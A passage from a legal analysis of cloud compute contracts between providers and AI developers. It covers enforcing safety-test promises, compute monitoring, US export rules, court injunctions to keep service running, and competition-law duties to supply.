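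In the opening case, the developer could tell the provider that it replaced the missing tests with equivalent ones, or that the missing tests didn't apply to the final version of the model. An auditor with access to the test logs could probably determine whether that was true. But a provider can't send in an auditor unless the contract allows it or the developer agrees.

When a developer releases a dangerous model, the release is public, so the dispute is over whether the model is dangerous enough to breach the contract. A provider that also sells the model can test it much as any customer could, but it would need experts to show a breach. If the developer then promised to withdraw the model, the provider could check whether the public service still offered it, but couldn't tell from hardware data whether the developer was still using it internally.

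US officials ran into the same difficulty in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers report foreign customers who trained models with "potential capabilities" for malicious cyber activity. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from a Georgetown University research centre, advised the department to proceed only with customer identification for now, because monitoring models would first require a way to determine their capabilities. A cloud company's legal team would find those capabilities no easier to define than the department did.

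Non-payment is the breach a provider can prove from its own records. A provider worried about a developer's model would therefore be wise to terminate over an overdue invoice if there is one. But the developer could then pay within the cure period and keep its cluster, and the model would still be untested.

### Objections to required monitoring

Developers have good commercial reasons to resist closer monitoring. Fist notes that the 2024 proposal would have had American cloud companies report on the training practices of foreign developers, who are often their direct competitors. Usage data can also reveal when a rival is training its next model and roughly how large it is. One response to these concerns is confidential computing, and another is that the readings Rahman and Tajdari used contain no code, training data or model weights. This protects a model's design but does little to hide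 when it is being trained.

Civil-liberties groups object to what providers would have to tell the government. In *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy*, the Center for Democracy & Technology says that the 2024 proposal would require disclosures of customer information that the US Stored Communications Act forbids without a subpoena or other legal process. It adds that collecting and keeping so much personal data may conflict with European privacy law. Heim and colleagues reply that oversight of frontier AI need cover only a few very large corporate customers, and that privacy law mainly protects individuals. This is a better answer to objections about monitoring frontier developers than to objections about the 2024 proposal, which would have required providers to establish whether each customer was foreign.

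The constitutional argument comes mainly from *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in a Harvard law journal, so it carries less weight than a court ruling. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. Lu argues that a court might treat a provider as the government's agent if the provider had no reason of its own to monitor customers, and that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy even on someone else's machines. Usage figures are less protected, because courts have long given weaker privacy protection to information people hand over to a business.

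A provider that monitors a developer to enforce their own contract is in a much stronger position, because it has its own purpose and the developer has agreed to the monitoring. Lu says that whether terms of service amount to consent depends on how specific and clear they are, and a negotiated clause should be more specific and clearer than click-through terms.

Lu's First Amendment argument is about the provider's own speech. She thinks the government can probably require providers to disclose routine facts, such as how much computing power a customer used or how long a training run lasted. She is more doubtful about requiring subjective judgements, such as whether a model is dangerous. She also argues that code is a form of expression, so forcing a provider to write decryption tools would be compelled speech. The government could answer that American courts have treated code as speech and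 still upheld rules aimed at what the code does. It could also avoid the issue by asking only for usage figures, but those can't show whether a developer skipped a test.

In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the industry group i2Coalition argued for a less intrusive approach, in which providers could meet the proposed reporting duty by relying on customers' own certifications about their models. Customers could still lie, but a certification puts a specific statement on record, which may be easier to prove false than a vague promise to act responsibly.

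### US customer-identification rules

The United States doesn't seem to have a general rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities, and to report certain training runs within fifteen days. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement, but the identification requirement also rested on an order from his first term. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still described the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and the department does not appear to have adopted or formally withdrawn it since.

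The government has instead approached customer identification through export controls. BIS had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 departs from that advice. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. That is roughly the sum of the individual ratings of 760 H100s.

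The rule also covers data centres that already serve such companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that those above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by about 17 February 2027, to continue serving them. BIS is accepting comments until 18 January, so the rule may change. WilmerHale questions whether existing law gives the agency authority over remote access, and BIS had supported a bill to expand that authority.

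Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to the restricted group. If the data centre won't provide the information, Katten says, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This discourages data centre operators from refusing to answer, but some may not be able to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators' existing compute contracts may not give them the information they need about who owns their customers, who those customers serve, and how both groups use the capacity.

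Operators will probably write such information rights into new contracts, and a provider could use the same negotiations to ask for safety records, though the November rule doesn't require it to. An American developer with no ties to restricted countries could skip every test it had promised, and its provider would have nothing to report under the rule.

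## Can a court order a provider to keep serving?

A court in the United States or England can order a provider to keep serving a developer, but judges treat such orders as exceptional and usually award money instead. A developer has its best chance at the start of a lawsuit, when it asks for service to continue only until trial. The result then depends mostly on whether the developer can buy compute elsewhere and whether it admits breaking the contract itself.

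### Keeping the chips on until trial

A developer that asks an American federal court for a preliminary injunction must show that it will probably win at trial and that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, which is harm that money could not later put right. It must also show that fairness between the parties favours an order and that an order would serve the public interest. The Supreme Court set out this test in Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008). Federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes the home states of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sometimes accept a weaker case on the merits. The developer then needs to raise only "serious questions" about who is right, if refusing an order would hurt it much more than granting one would hurt the provider.

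English judges start from American Cyanamid v Ethicon, a 1975 decision of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. The developer must show a serious question to try, which is easier than showing that it will probably win. The judge then asks whether damages would compensate the developer if it lost service now and won later, and whether they would compensate the provider if it had to keep serving now and won later. If damages would not compensate both, the judge weighs the harm each would suffer from a wrong decision.

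To get an order before trial, the developer has to promise to pay the provider's losses if the developer then loses at trial. This promise can be expensive. Phillips (2020) describes *VTB Commodities Trading DAC v JSC Antipinsky Refinery*, in which the commodity trader VTB had prepaid about €195 million to a Russian refinery that was selling the same oil products to others. VTB obtained an order requiring delivery, and a judge then made it put up $30 million as security for its promise. A cloud provider's loss would normally be the difference between what the developer pays and what someone else would have paid for the same chips. If a developer pays $50 million a month and a rival has offered $65 million, the developer could owe $180 million after a year's wait for trial.

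The VTB case also shows how long an interim order can last. VTB went to court on 29 April 2019 and obtained an order the same day. A second judge replaced it with a longer one on 30 April. In December, after hearing both sides in full, Lord Justice Phillips discharged the delivery order because the case was not exceptional enough to justify it. By then it had been in force for more than seven months. In that time, a developer might move most of its work elsewhere, though it would still be liable for the provider's losses.

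Many large contracts send disputes to private arbitrators, but courts can sometimes still intervene. VTB's contracts provided for arbitration in London, and the English Arbitration Act let a judge act without the arbitrators' permission while the matter was urgent. Once the urgency had passed, VTB needed that permission to ask the court to continue the order.

### Why courts rarely order performance

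Specific performance is a final order to carry out the contract, and a court normally refuses it when damages would be enough. A buyer whose supplier defaults can ordinarily buy the same thing elsewhere and claim the extra cost from the supplier. Forcing the supplier to perform might waste resources when both sides could settle at a lower cost with a payment.

Judges also dislike orders that require someone to carry on a business. The leading English example is *Co-Operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores*, decided in May 1997. Argyll had promised in its lease to keep a Safeway supermarket open in a Sheffield shopping centre, but decided to close the store because it was losing money. The Court of Appeal ordered Argyll to keep its promise, but the House of Lords reversed the order, as The Independent's *Law Report* recorded.

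Lord Hoffmann worried mainly that the parties would keep returning to court to argue about whether Argyll was running the shop properly. The court could enforce its order only by punishing contempt, which is a clumsy way to settle arguments about how to run a supermarket. He also thought that forcing Argyll to trade at a loss might cost it far more than the closure cost its landlord. A final order is also hard to change when circumstances change. He knew of no English case in which a court had varied one, except where a statute had legalised the forbidden activity.

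In *C H Giles and Co v Morris* (1972), Mr Justice Megarry challenged the objection about supervision. He pointed out that courts don't normally send officers to check that a defendant is obeying. Defendants obey because they know the other side can bring evidence of disobedience and ask the court to punish them. This is a good answer when the order is precise, such as an order to hand over a building, but a weaker one when people can reasonably disagree about what the order requires.

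Vertex v Powergen, an English High Court decision of 2006, applied similar reasoning to a service contract. Vertex handled customer services for the energy supplier Powergen, which gave notice to end the arrangement. Vertex asked for an injunction to stop Powergen acting on the notice. Mr Justice Tomlinson refused because the contract needed close cooperation between companies that had fallen out, and its obligations were too loosely defined to enforce by injunction. Vertex was a supplier trying to keep its customer, while in the usual compute dispute the customer is trying to keep its supplier, but the difficulty of forcing two unwilling companies to work together is the same.

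### The oil-crisis cases

Courts were more willing to order supply in the 1970s, when buyers could not easily replace oil and gas. In Sky Petroleum v VIP Petroleum (1974), a company with a chain of filling stations had agreed to buy all its fuel from one supplier for ten years. LawTeacher's *Sky Petroleum v VIP Petroleum* (2019) explains that the supplier tried to end the contract during the 1973 oil crisis, alleging that the buyer had broken its credit terms. Mr Justice Goulding found that the buyer had little prospect of getting fuel elsewhere and so was in serious danger of going out of business before trial. He ordered the supplier to keep delivering until then.

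Goulding granted the order even though the supplier alleged that the buyer had broken the credit terms. He did not have to decide whether that was true, because the order was meant to keep the buyer in business until a trial could settle the question. He also acknowledged that the order, though worded as a ban on withholding fuel, was in substance an order to supply it.

American courts went further and made final orders. *Laclede Gas Company v. Amoco Oil Company* (Ross, 1975) was a dispute over propane for housing developments in Missouri. Only Laclede could cancel the contract, and it could do so each year. After quarrels over rationing and price, Amoco gave seventeen days' notice in May 1973 that it was ending the contract, arguing that such a one-sided arrangement did not bind it. The appeals court held that the contract was valid and told the trial court to order Amoco to perform it.

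Amoco's best argument was that Laclede could already get propane from other suppliers and on the open market. Judge Ross answered that Laclede had bought a long-term supply and probably could not find another supplier willing to commit for that long. Even if it could, the trouble and cost of rearranging distribution could not be estimated in advance. Amoco also objected that the court would have to supervise the supply for years, but Ross thought this would take little work and that the households who needed gas had a clear interest in getting it. The Eighth Circuit's *Laclede Gas Company v. Amoco Oil Company* (1976) confirms that the trial court then ordered Amoco to keep supplying propane.

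In Florida, *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. Gulf Oil Corp* (King, 1975) likewise held an oil company to its contract. Gulf had threatened to cut off the airline's jet fuel unless it paid more than the agreed price. The court granted a preliminary injunction and upheld the contract after trial, according to LSD.Law's *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil Corp*. The parties had agreed to the injunction, which weakens it as a precedent. But Judge King then ordered Gulf to perform, which he thought was the natural remedy when a cut-off would throw an airline into chaos.

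English judges usually won't order a seller to deliver goods that have not yet been set aside for the buyer, and they have kept the exception narrow. Phillips described Sky Petroleum as the only case that had overridden the rule. VTB argued that, in practice, its oil came only from one refinery, but Phillips saw no general market failure and no large supplier exploiting one to put a customer out of business.

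A customer can be refused an order for continued supply even if the replacement is expensive. In *Burns Philp (SS) Co Ltd v Canplast (Fiji) Ltd* (1985), in the Supreme Court of Fiji, a biscuit maker sought an order against a supplier that had stopped delivering tins. Another company could make them, but the biscuit maker said the price would wipe out its profit. The judge refused the order, partly because the supplier denied that there was a contract, but also because the biscuit maker could buy the more expensive tins and recover the difference as damages if it won.

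### Which cases does a reserved cluster resemble?

A developer that has rented a cluster for five years and can't find another is in a similar position to the filling stations in Sky Petroleum, because it too may be out of business by the time of trial. Laclede would help a developer that could rent a few chips by the hour but couldn't replace a large cluster on a long contract, because a court that followed Judge Ross would compare the cluster with another long-term cluster rather than with whatever capacity was for sale that week.

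A developer with several large suppliers has a much weaker claim to an injunction, because losing one site among many would probably cause expense and delay but not put it out of business. The provider would argue that damages could cover those losses. A smaller developer with one cluster therefore has the stronger case, even though it usually had less bargaining power when it signed the contract.

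It also matters whether the customer has dedicated machines or draws on a shared pool. An order to keep a particular hall of machines running for one customer resembles an order to deliver goods that the seller has already set aside. A claim to a set number of chip-hours from a shared pool looks more like VTB's claim to oil from a common stock, where an injunction would have put one buyer ahead of others with their own claims. If the provider has already promised the cluster to someone else, a judge may have to consider that customer's contract too.

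A court would probably find it easier to supervise a compute provider than the supermarket. The parties can usually measure how many chips are working and for how many hours, and the contract may already specify the required availability. In a bare-metal arrangement, the provider mostly has to supply power, cooling, a network and repairs. A managed service needs more cooperation, and an order to provide it for years could bring the parties back to court repeatedly over slow repairs and security changes. Lord Hoffmann was worried about this kind of repeated litigation.

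Argyll is also less persuasive on cost, because a compute provider under an injunction still gets paid, whereas the supermarket would have had to trade at a loss. The provider may really be objecting because it wants the chips for its own models. It would then be asking the court to let it break a contract because the product had become more valuable, an argument that failed for the suppliers in Sky Petroleum and Eastern Air Lines.

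In England, a developer that has no replacement provider and seriously disputes the alleged breach has a respectable case for an order that keeps the service running until trial. An English court seems much less likely to order service for the remaining years of the contract. The American cases give better support for a final order, but Laclede and Eastern Air Lines involved households and airline passengers, and the suppliers had poor excuses for leaving.

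### Parler's claim against Amazon

The best-known court case on a cloud company's right to cut off a customer is Parler's suit against AWS in January 2021. FindLaw's *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc* reproduces the order by Judge Barbara Rothstein of the federal court in Seattle. Parler was a social network popular with American conservatives. On 9 January, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend all services just before midnight on 10 January. AWS said that Parler could not keep violent content off its site and was a risk to public safety. Parler sued on the morning of 11 January, when it was already offline, so it was asking the court to restore its service.

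Parler made three claims. It alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter to restrain competition, that AWS had broken their contract, and that AWS had unlawfully interfered with Parler's business expectations. The competition claim failed at this stage because Parler had no evidence that the two companies had acted together. (Whether competition law ever obliges a provider to serve is a separate question.)

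In its contract claim, Parler (2021) argued in a brief of 13 January that AWS could terminate for a material breach only if the breach remained uncured 30 days after notice, and that AWS had cut it off little more than 24 hours after giving notice. AWS replied that Parler had broken the acceptable use policy, and that in any case AWS had suspended the account rather than terminated it.

Judge Rothstein pointed to the next clause of the agreement, omitted from Parler's argument, which allowed AWS to terminate immediately on notice whenever it had a right to suspend. The suspension section gave it that right if it determined the customer was in breach. It therefore made no difference whether AWS had suspended or terminated the account. Parler hadn't denied that posts on its site broke the policy, and it had acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. The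 judge concluded that Parler was unlikely to win.

On irreparable harm, Parler said that it faced "extinction". The judge accepted that the threat of going out of business can count as irreparable harm, but a claimant has to show that the harm is likely, not merely possible, and AWS disputed that it was. She made no finding on the point. Parler had also damaged its own case by conceding that damages could compensate much of the harm, a concession that a developer's lawyers would be wise not to repeat. (Parler was back online with another host about five weeks after the cut-off.)

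The judge then considered the hardship on each side and the public interest. Parler might suffer more financially, but an injunction would have required AWS to host violent content before Parler had a working system to remove it. She rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured this, and refused the injunction. She did not dismiss Parler's claims, so the ruling decided only whether AWS had to serve Parler while the case continued.

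Parler suggests that a court may well read AWS-style suspension terms literally. A literal reading would hurt the developer in the opening case, because the developer may be unable to deny that it left the promised tests half done. The provider would also have a public-safety argument, but it would be more speculative than in Parler, where the court could read the violent posts. An untested model may turn out to be harmless.

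### Two disputes over Microsoft's services

In July 2025 the Indian refiner Nayara Energy asked the Delhi High Court to make Microsoft restore its services. Microsoft had cut Nayara off after the European Union imposed sanctions that covered the company, which has large Russian shareholders. Nayara said that its employees could not open their official email (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, 2025) and that Microsoft had relied only on its "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025).

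Nayara asked for temporary relief under the Indian arbitration statute, arguing that the suspension broke its service agreement. Bar and Bench's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that the court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Verdictum's *Nayara Energy vs Microsoft Corporation* reports that Microsoft restored the services before the next hearing, two days later. Yadav (2025), in *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services*, reports that the judge let Nayara withdraw the case and return to court if the problem recurred.

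The Delhi court therefore never decided whether Microsoft was allowed to suspend the service. The speed of the reversal suggests the lawsuit put some pressure on the company, but Microsoft may have changed its reading of the sanctions or responded to pressure from elsewhere.

In 2022, a Dutch court issued an order against Microsoft in favour of the trustees of Amsterdam Trade Bank. The United States had imposed sanctions on the Russian-owned bank in April of that year. Microsoft then cut off the email accounts of the bank and its staff, and Amazon gave notice of a similar move, according to GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*. The bank went into bankruptcy on 22 April. The trustees needed its records and believed most of them were in Microsoft's cloud.

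VBK's *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie* (2022), a Dutch law firm's account of the case, says that the judge gave Microsoft 48 hours to provide access and forbade it to delete anything. The penalty was €10 million for each day without access or each deletion, up to €100 million. Microsoft had argued that helping might break the sanctions and that the trustees should first ask the American and European authorities for an exception, but the judge thought that Microsoft ran no significant risk. Wessels's *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies* (2023) adds that seeking exceptions would have taken months while thousands of creditors waited. By 5 May, two days after the ruling, a trustee had told Bloomberg Law that the parties were close to an agreement and that he didn't expect a fine (*Microsoft Close to Deal on Amsterdam Trade Bank Files*, 2022).

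This is good evidence that a court can make a large cloud company act within days, even when the company fears breaking foreign law. But the court did not order Microsoft to keep a working bank online. The trustees relied on a Dutch bankruptcy statute that requires third parties to hand over a bankrupt company's records, and a solvent developer in a contract dispute has no such right. Wessels suspects that Microsoft's conduct irritated the judge, who complained that Microsoft hadn't disclosed which of its companies the trustees should sue. A developer should know which company in the provider's group signed its contract before it needs an urgent injunction.

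VBK suggests that Microsoft may have deliberately waited for an order so that it could justify itself to the sanctions authorities afterwards. A provider caught between a developer and a regulator might do the same, because losing the case would give it an order to show the regulator as its reason for keeping the service running.

### When the developer has broken the contract

A developer's own breach matters most when it is undisputed. The buyer in Sky Petroleum got its order despite an allegation of breach, while Parler failed to get one largely because it couldn't rebut the allegation against it. Injunctions and specific performance are discretionary remedies, so a judge may refuse them to a developer that won't meet its own obligations under the contract. The developer in the opening case could improve its position by offering to take the model offline and finish the tests while the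 case continued. The judge could make the order conditional on that promise, and the court would then be enforcing the provider's safety term.

A developer that admits a breach may still be able to argue that the provider didn't follow the contract's termination procedure, which is usually its most promising argument. If the contract gives the developer 30 days to cure a breach and gives the provider no separate right to suspend service, cutting the developer off on the tenth day is wrongful termination even if the breach is real. The provider might reply that this breach can't be cured. A developer can withdraw an online model and test it properly, but it can't recover weights it has published for anyone to download.

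The developer may not gain much from winning this argument. If it could not have cured the breach, proper notice would have given it only another twenty days, and its damages might cover little more than that period. Its remedy is similarly limited if the provider could have terminated for convenience. A court would have little reason to make SpaceX serve Anthropic past the date when a valid 90-day notice would have ended the contract.

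The developer can also argue that the provider waived its right to object. A provider that learns about skipped tests, says nothing and accepts another year of payments will struggle to terminate over those tests later. But large contracts commonly state that delay doesn't waive a right, and a provider's friendliness may not be enough. Parler's chief executive said AWS had seemed to want to expand their relationship, but Parler still didn't get its injunction.

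If the provider also builds models, a developer might argue that the tests are a pretext and that the provider just wants its chips back. In English law this argument usually fails if the provider does have a contractual right to leave, because a party can use such a right for selfish reasons. The argument may help where the provider must first make a judgement, for example that the developer's model is dangerous, because courts generally expect a party to exercise that kind of discretion honestly and rationally. Courts in American states imply a duty of good faith into contracts, with similar effect, but they don't normally use it to override an express right to leave.

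Evidence of pretext is hard to find before trial, when neither side has had to hand over its internal messages. Parler claimed that AWS had revealed its real motive by treating Twitter more leniently for the same kind of content. The comparison failed because an AWS executive swore that AWS did not host Twitter's main service.

### When a cap makes damages inadequate

Judges prefer damages because they assume money will put the claimant roughly where performance would have. That assumption can fail under standard compute contracts, which commonly cap liability and exclude lost profits. A young developer that is cut off loses mostly profits, customers and investment.

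Suppose a developer pays $120 million a year for a cluster and has four years left on its contract, which caps the provider's liability at one year's fees. A rival offers the provider $170 million a year for the same machines. By switching, the provider would earn an extra $200 million over the four years, pay $120 million in damages and still be $80 million better off, even if the developer lost a business worth $1 billion. Unless a court grants an injunction or the cap doesn't apply, the provider can in effect pay to get out of the contract.

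Under English law, a developer can argue that damages are an inadequate remedy because its contract limits them. In Vertex, Tomlinson thought that a party that had agreed to such a limit could not make this argument. The Court of Appeal rejected that approach in AB v CD (2014), a dispute over a licence to market an online trading platform, and held that a judge may take a cap or exclusion into account when deciding whether damages are adequate. The parties had agreed to restrict the compensation for a breach, but not that either of them could break the contract by paying that amount.

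But a cap doesn't guarantee an injunction. VTB argued that exclusion clauses might prevent it from recovering its losses, but it still failed because other buyers had claims to the same oil and the market was working normally. American law is less settled on this point, and some judges may hold a well-advised company to the limits it negotiated.

Damages may also be worthless because the provider can't pay them, which is a real possibility with a specialist provider that has borrowed heavily to buy chips. That gives the developer another reason to ask for the service itself, but a court may still refuse. When VTB told the court that the refinery probably couldn't pay, Phillips treated the refinery's financial trouble as a reason to refuse the order, since other creditors might have equal or better claims to what was left.

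## Do competition or utility laws create a duty to supply?

A developer can't sue for breach of contract if the provider has followed the contract. SpaceX, for example, can end its agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice without giving a reason once the fixed periods are over. To keep the machines longer, Anthropic would need a duty to supply from outside the contract, and it would probably look first to competition law. American competition law almost never imposes such a duty on a company acting alone. European law does so more readily, and Germany and France also protect customers that depend heavily on one supplier. A serious safety breach would probably justify refusing to supply under all of these laws, though in Europe the provider might have to show that its response was proportionate.

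### The American rule and its exceptions

In United States v. Colgate (1919), the Supreme Court held that a business may generally choose its customers, provided it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Even a monopolist has no general duty to help its rivals. Judges worry that forced sharing would discourage companies from building valuable assets, and that courts would end up setting prices.

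The main exception comes from Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had turned down profitable sales without a convincing business reason, which suggested that it wanted to weaken its rival.

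The Court kept this exception narrow in Verizon v. Trinko (2004). A customer of a rival phone company complained that Verizon had not given rivals the network access that a telecommunications statute required. The Court held that this was not monopolisation, and placed Aspen "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so its reluctance revealed little about its motives.

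In FTC v. Qualcomm (2020), the Ninth Circuit drew a test from these cases. The company must have ended a voluntary and profitable course of dealing in something it already sells to similar customers. Its only conceivable reason must also have been to give up short-term profit in order to exclude competition. A cloud provider that drops a paying developer has plainly ended profitable dealings, but it gives up no short-term profit if someone else will pay more for the chips. A genuine safety breach would also defeat the claim, because it is a conceivable reason unrelated to excluding competition.

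The developer would probably lose before reaching that point, because it must first prove that the provider has monopoly power or is close to getting it. Courts in the Ninth Circuit usually look for a market share of about 65%, and no cloud provider seems to be near that.

A developer could also invoke the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist must share something that competitors need and can't reasonably duplicate. In MCI v. AT&T (1983), an appeals court added that sharing must be feasible. The Supreme Court noted in Trinko that it had never recognised the doctrine, and declined to adopt or reject it. A developer might argue that a cluster is essential when every other provider is sold out, but the provider could answer that because of the same shortage, it has no spare machines to share.

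State law may soon give developers another route. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that California has enacted its own ban on unlawful monopolisation, which takes effect in 2027. California's courts have not yet decided whether to treat refusals to deal more strictly than federal courts do.

### The European test

EU competition law applies to dominant companies, meaning those with enough market power to act largely independently of competitors and customers. EU courts presume dominance at a market share of 50% and sometimes find it at lower shares. Unlike American law, EU law gives dominant companies a special responsibility not to distort competition.

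The strict test for refusals to supply comes from Oscar Bronner v Mediaprint (1998). A small Austrian newspaper wanted a larger rival to carry its copies through the only nationwide home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that the refusal would be unlawful only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, it had no objective justification, and the newspaper couldn't do without the service. The newspaper could use shops, kiosks or the post, even if these were less convenient. To show that nobody could build a second network, the newspaper would have had to prove that one was uneconomic even for a publisher as large as its rival.

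In February 2025, the court held in Alphabet v AGCM that this test doesn't cover every refusal. Italy's competition authority had fined Google about €102 million for declining to make Android Auto work with an app from the energy company Enel that helped drivers find and book charging points. The court held that access need not be indispensable if the dominant company built its platform for other companies to use as well as itself. Google could still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or was technically impossible.

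Cloud companies build data centres largely to rent them out, so a developer could argue that it doesn't have to prove that no other compute exists. But Android Auto concerned software that many apps can use at once, while a chip that one developer is using isn't available to another. A court might therefore hesitate to extend the ruling to scarce chips.

Older cases give existing customers extra protection. In United Brands (1978), a dominant banana supplier cut off a Danish distributor that had helped advertise a competitor's bananas. The court held that a dominant supplier can't stop supplying a long-standing customer that follows normal commercial practice and places ordinary orders. The supplier may protect its commercial interests, but only by proportionate means.

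A safety breach gives a provider a reasonable justification under United Brands, since a customer that breaks an important promise isn't following normal commercial practice. But Hilti v Commission (1991) makes that justification harder to rely on. Hilti, a dominant maker of nail guns, had made it hard for customers to use other companies' nails, and claimed that those nails were dangerous. The EU's lower court held that it isn't a dominant company's role to act on its own initiative against products it considers dangerous. Britain had safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti hadn't asked those authorities to act.

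A provider that enforces a safety term the developer agreed to is in a better position than Hilti, which imposed its own view on outsiders. In the opening case, the provider's position would also be stronger if it had reported the skipped tests to the authority responsible for them, if there was one. Before switching off the whole cluster, the provider could ask the developer to take the new model offline. If the developer refused, the provider would have a strong case that ending supply was proportionate.

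In the third quarter of 2026, the European Commission adopted guidance on exclusionary conduct by dominant companies, according to Legal 500. It explains how the Commission intends to apply the law, but the courts still decide what the law means.

### Dependent customers in Germany and France

German competition law also covers companies that aren't dominant. Section 20 of the Competition Act applies when a customer lacks sufficient and reasonable alternatives to a supplier that is clearly more powerful. Such a supplier may not unfairly obstruct the customer or treat it differently from other customers without good reason. Since 2021 the rule has protected large customers as well as small ones.

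A developer that has built its software around one provider's chips might qualify even without an exclusivity clause. Anthropic, whose position BCLP calls "managed dependence", would find it harder to prove it had no reasonable alternative than a developer with a single cluster would.

German courts can order a supplier to deal after weighing both sides' interests, but they may protect the customer only until it has had time to adapt. A serious safety breach would weigh heavily in the provider's favor. German contract law normally requires a warning, or time to fix the problem, before a party can end a long-term contract for breach. The ten days in the opening case might therefore be too short, unless the breach was so serious that no warning could help.

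Separately, Article L. 442-1 of the French Commercial Code requires a company that breaks off an established commercial relationship to give written notice that reflects how long the relationship has lasted. A court may decide that the notice in the contract was too short, but a company that gives eighteen months' notice can't be held liable on that ground. If a provider gave three months' notice, as its contract allowed, and a judge decided that ten were due, the developer could claim the profit margin it lost in the missing seven months.

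The rule therefore usually leads to compensation rather than continued compute, although French judges hearing urgent cases have sometimes ordered a relationship to continue temporarily. The rule also has an exception that suits safety enforcement: a company may leave without notice if the other side has failed to perform its obligations. French courts require the failure to be serious. Skipping safety tests that the contract made a condition of release would probably qualify, but filing a test report two days late probably wouldn't.

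French law also prohibits abuse of economic dependence where it could affect competition. In 2020, France's competition authority fined Apple €1.1 billion, partly for its treatment of independent shops that sold mostly Apple products. The authority found that these shops often couldn't get new products while Apple's own shops had them in stock. An appeal court later cut the total to about €372 million. A developer whose provider kept scarce chips for its own models could make a similar complaint. (French courts have disagreed over whether the notice rule applies to a contract governed by foreign law, which matters because large compute contracts often choose American or English law.)

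### When the provider sells rival models

According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers might put their own compute needs first. It added that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which could affect how they allocate compute and how hard they try to sell its models. A specialist that rents out chips but makes no models has much less reason to use a safety complaint to hurt a developer. Some providers also own shares in the developers they supply, which gives them a reason to be patient.

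If a large cloud provider dropped a developer for not finishing safety tests and gave the cluster to its own AI division, an American court would probably still side with the provider, which could point to the unfinished tests and has an obvious use for the chips. In Europe, a developer that could show the provider was dominant would have a better chance of getting the court to examine the safety reason closely. The best evidence of pretext might be the provider's own behaviour, such as releasing its own models after skipping the same tests or ignoring similar breaches by customers that didn't compete with it.

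The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined these conflicts in a January 2025 staff report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The staff warned that the partnerships could affect other companies' access to compute, make it harder for developers to switch provider, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. But they didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law, and they didn't recommend a duty to supply.

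Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships under merger law and concluded in 2024 and 2025 that none qualified for a full investigation. It was more critical of the cloud market itself. Its July 2025 report found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the UK market and entrenched market power, and that customers very rarely switched providers, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026). Google had about 10%, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* (2026).

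The CMA's inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it require or forbid particular conduct (Kirkwood 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). In principle, the CMA could use this power to require a provider to deal with customers on fair terms. But in March 2026 it decided not to pursue the designations and accepted voluntary commitments on data-transfer fees and on making the companies' clouds work together. Neither commitment obliges Amazon or Microsoft to keep renting chips to a developer it wants to drop.

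The CMA has since proposed to designate Microsoft for its business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision*, 2026). That designation wouldn't cover compute. The market shares also describe cloud services as a whole, while a court considering a refusal to supply might look only at large AI clusters. Amazon and Microsoft might have less power in that narrower market, because companies such as SpaceX and CoreWeave also sell such clusters.

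US lawmakers reintroduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in June 2026. The bill would limit how the largest technology companies favour their own products. Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026) objects that the bill would apply without proof of market power and would presume many common practices illegal. A company could defend a practice as necessary for users' privacy or security, but an opinion article in the Washington Examiner points out that it would need "clear and convincing evidence". A provider worried about an untested model might struggle to meet that standard, especially if the danger was to the public rather than its own users. It is also unclear whether renting out chips would count as running a platform under the bill.

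### Common carriers and utilities

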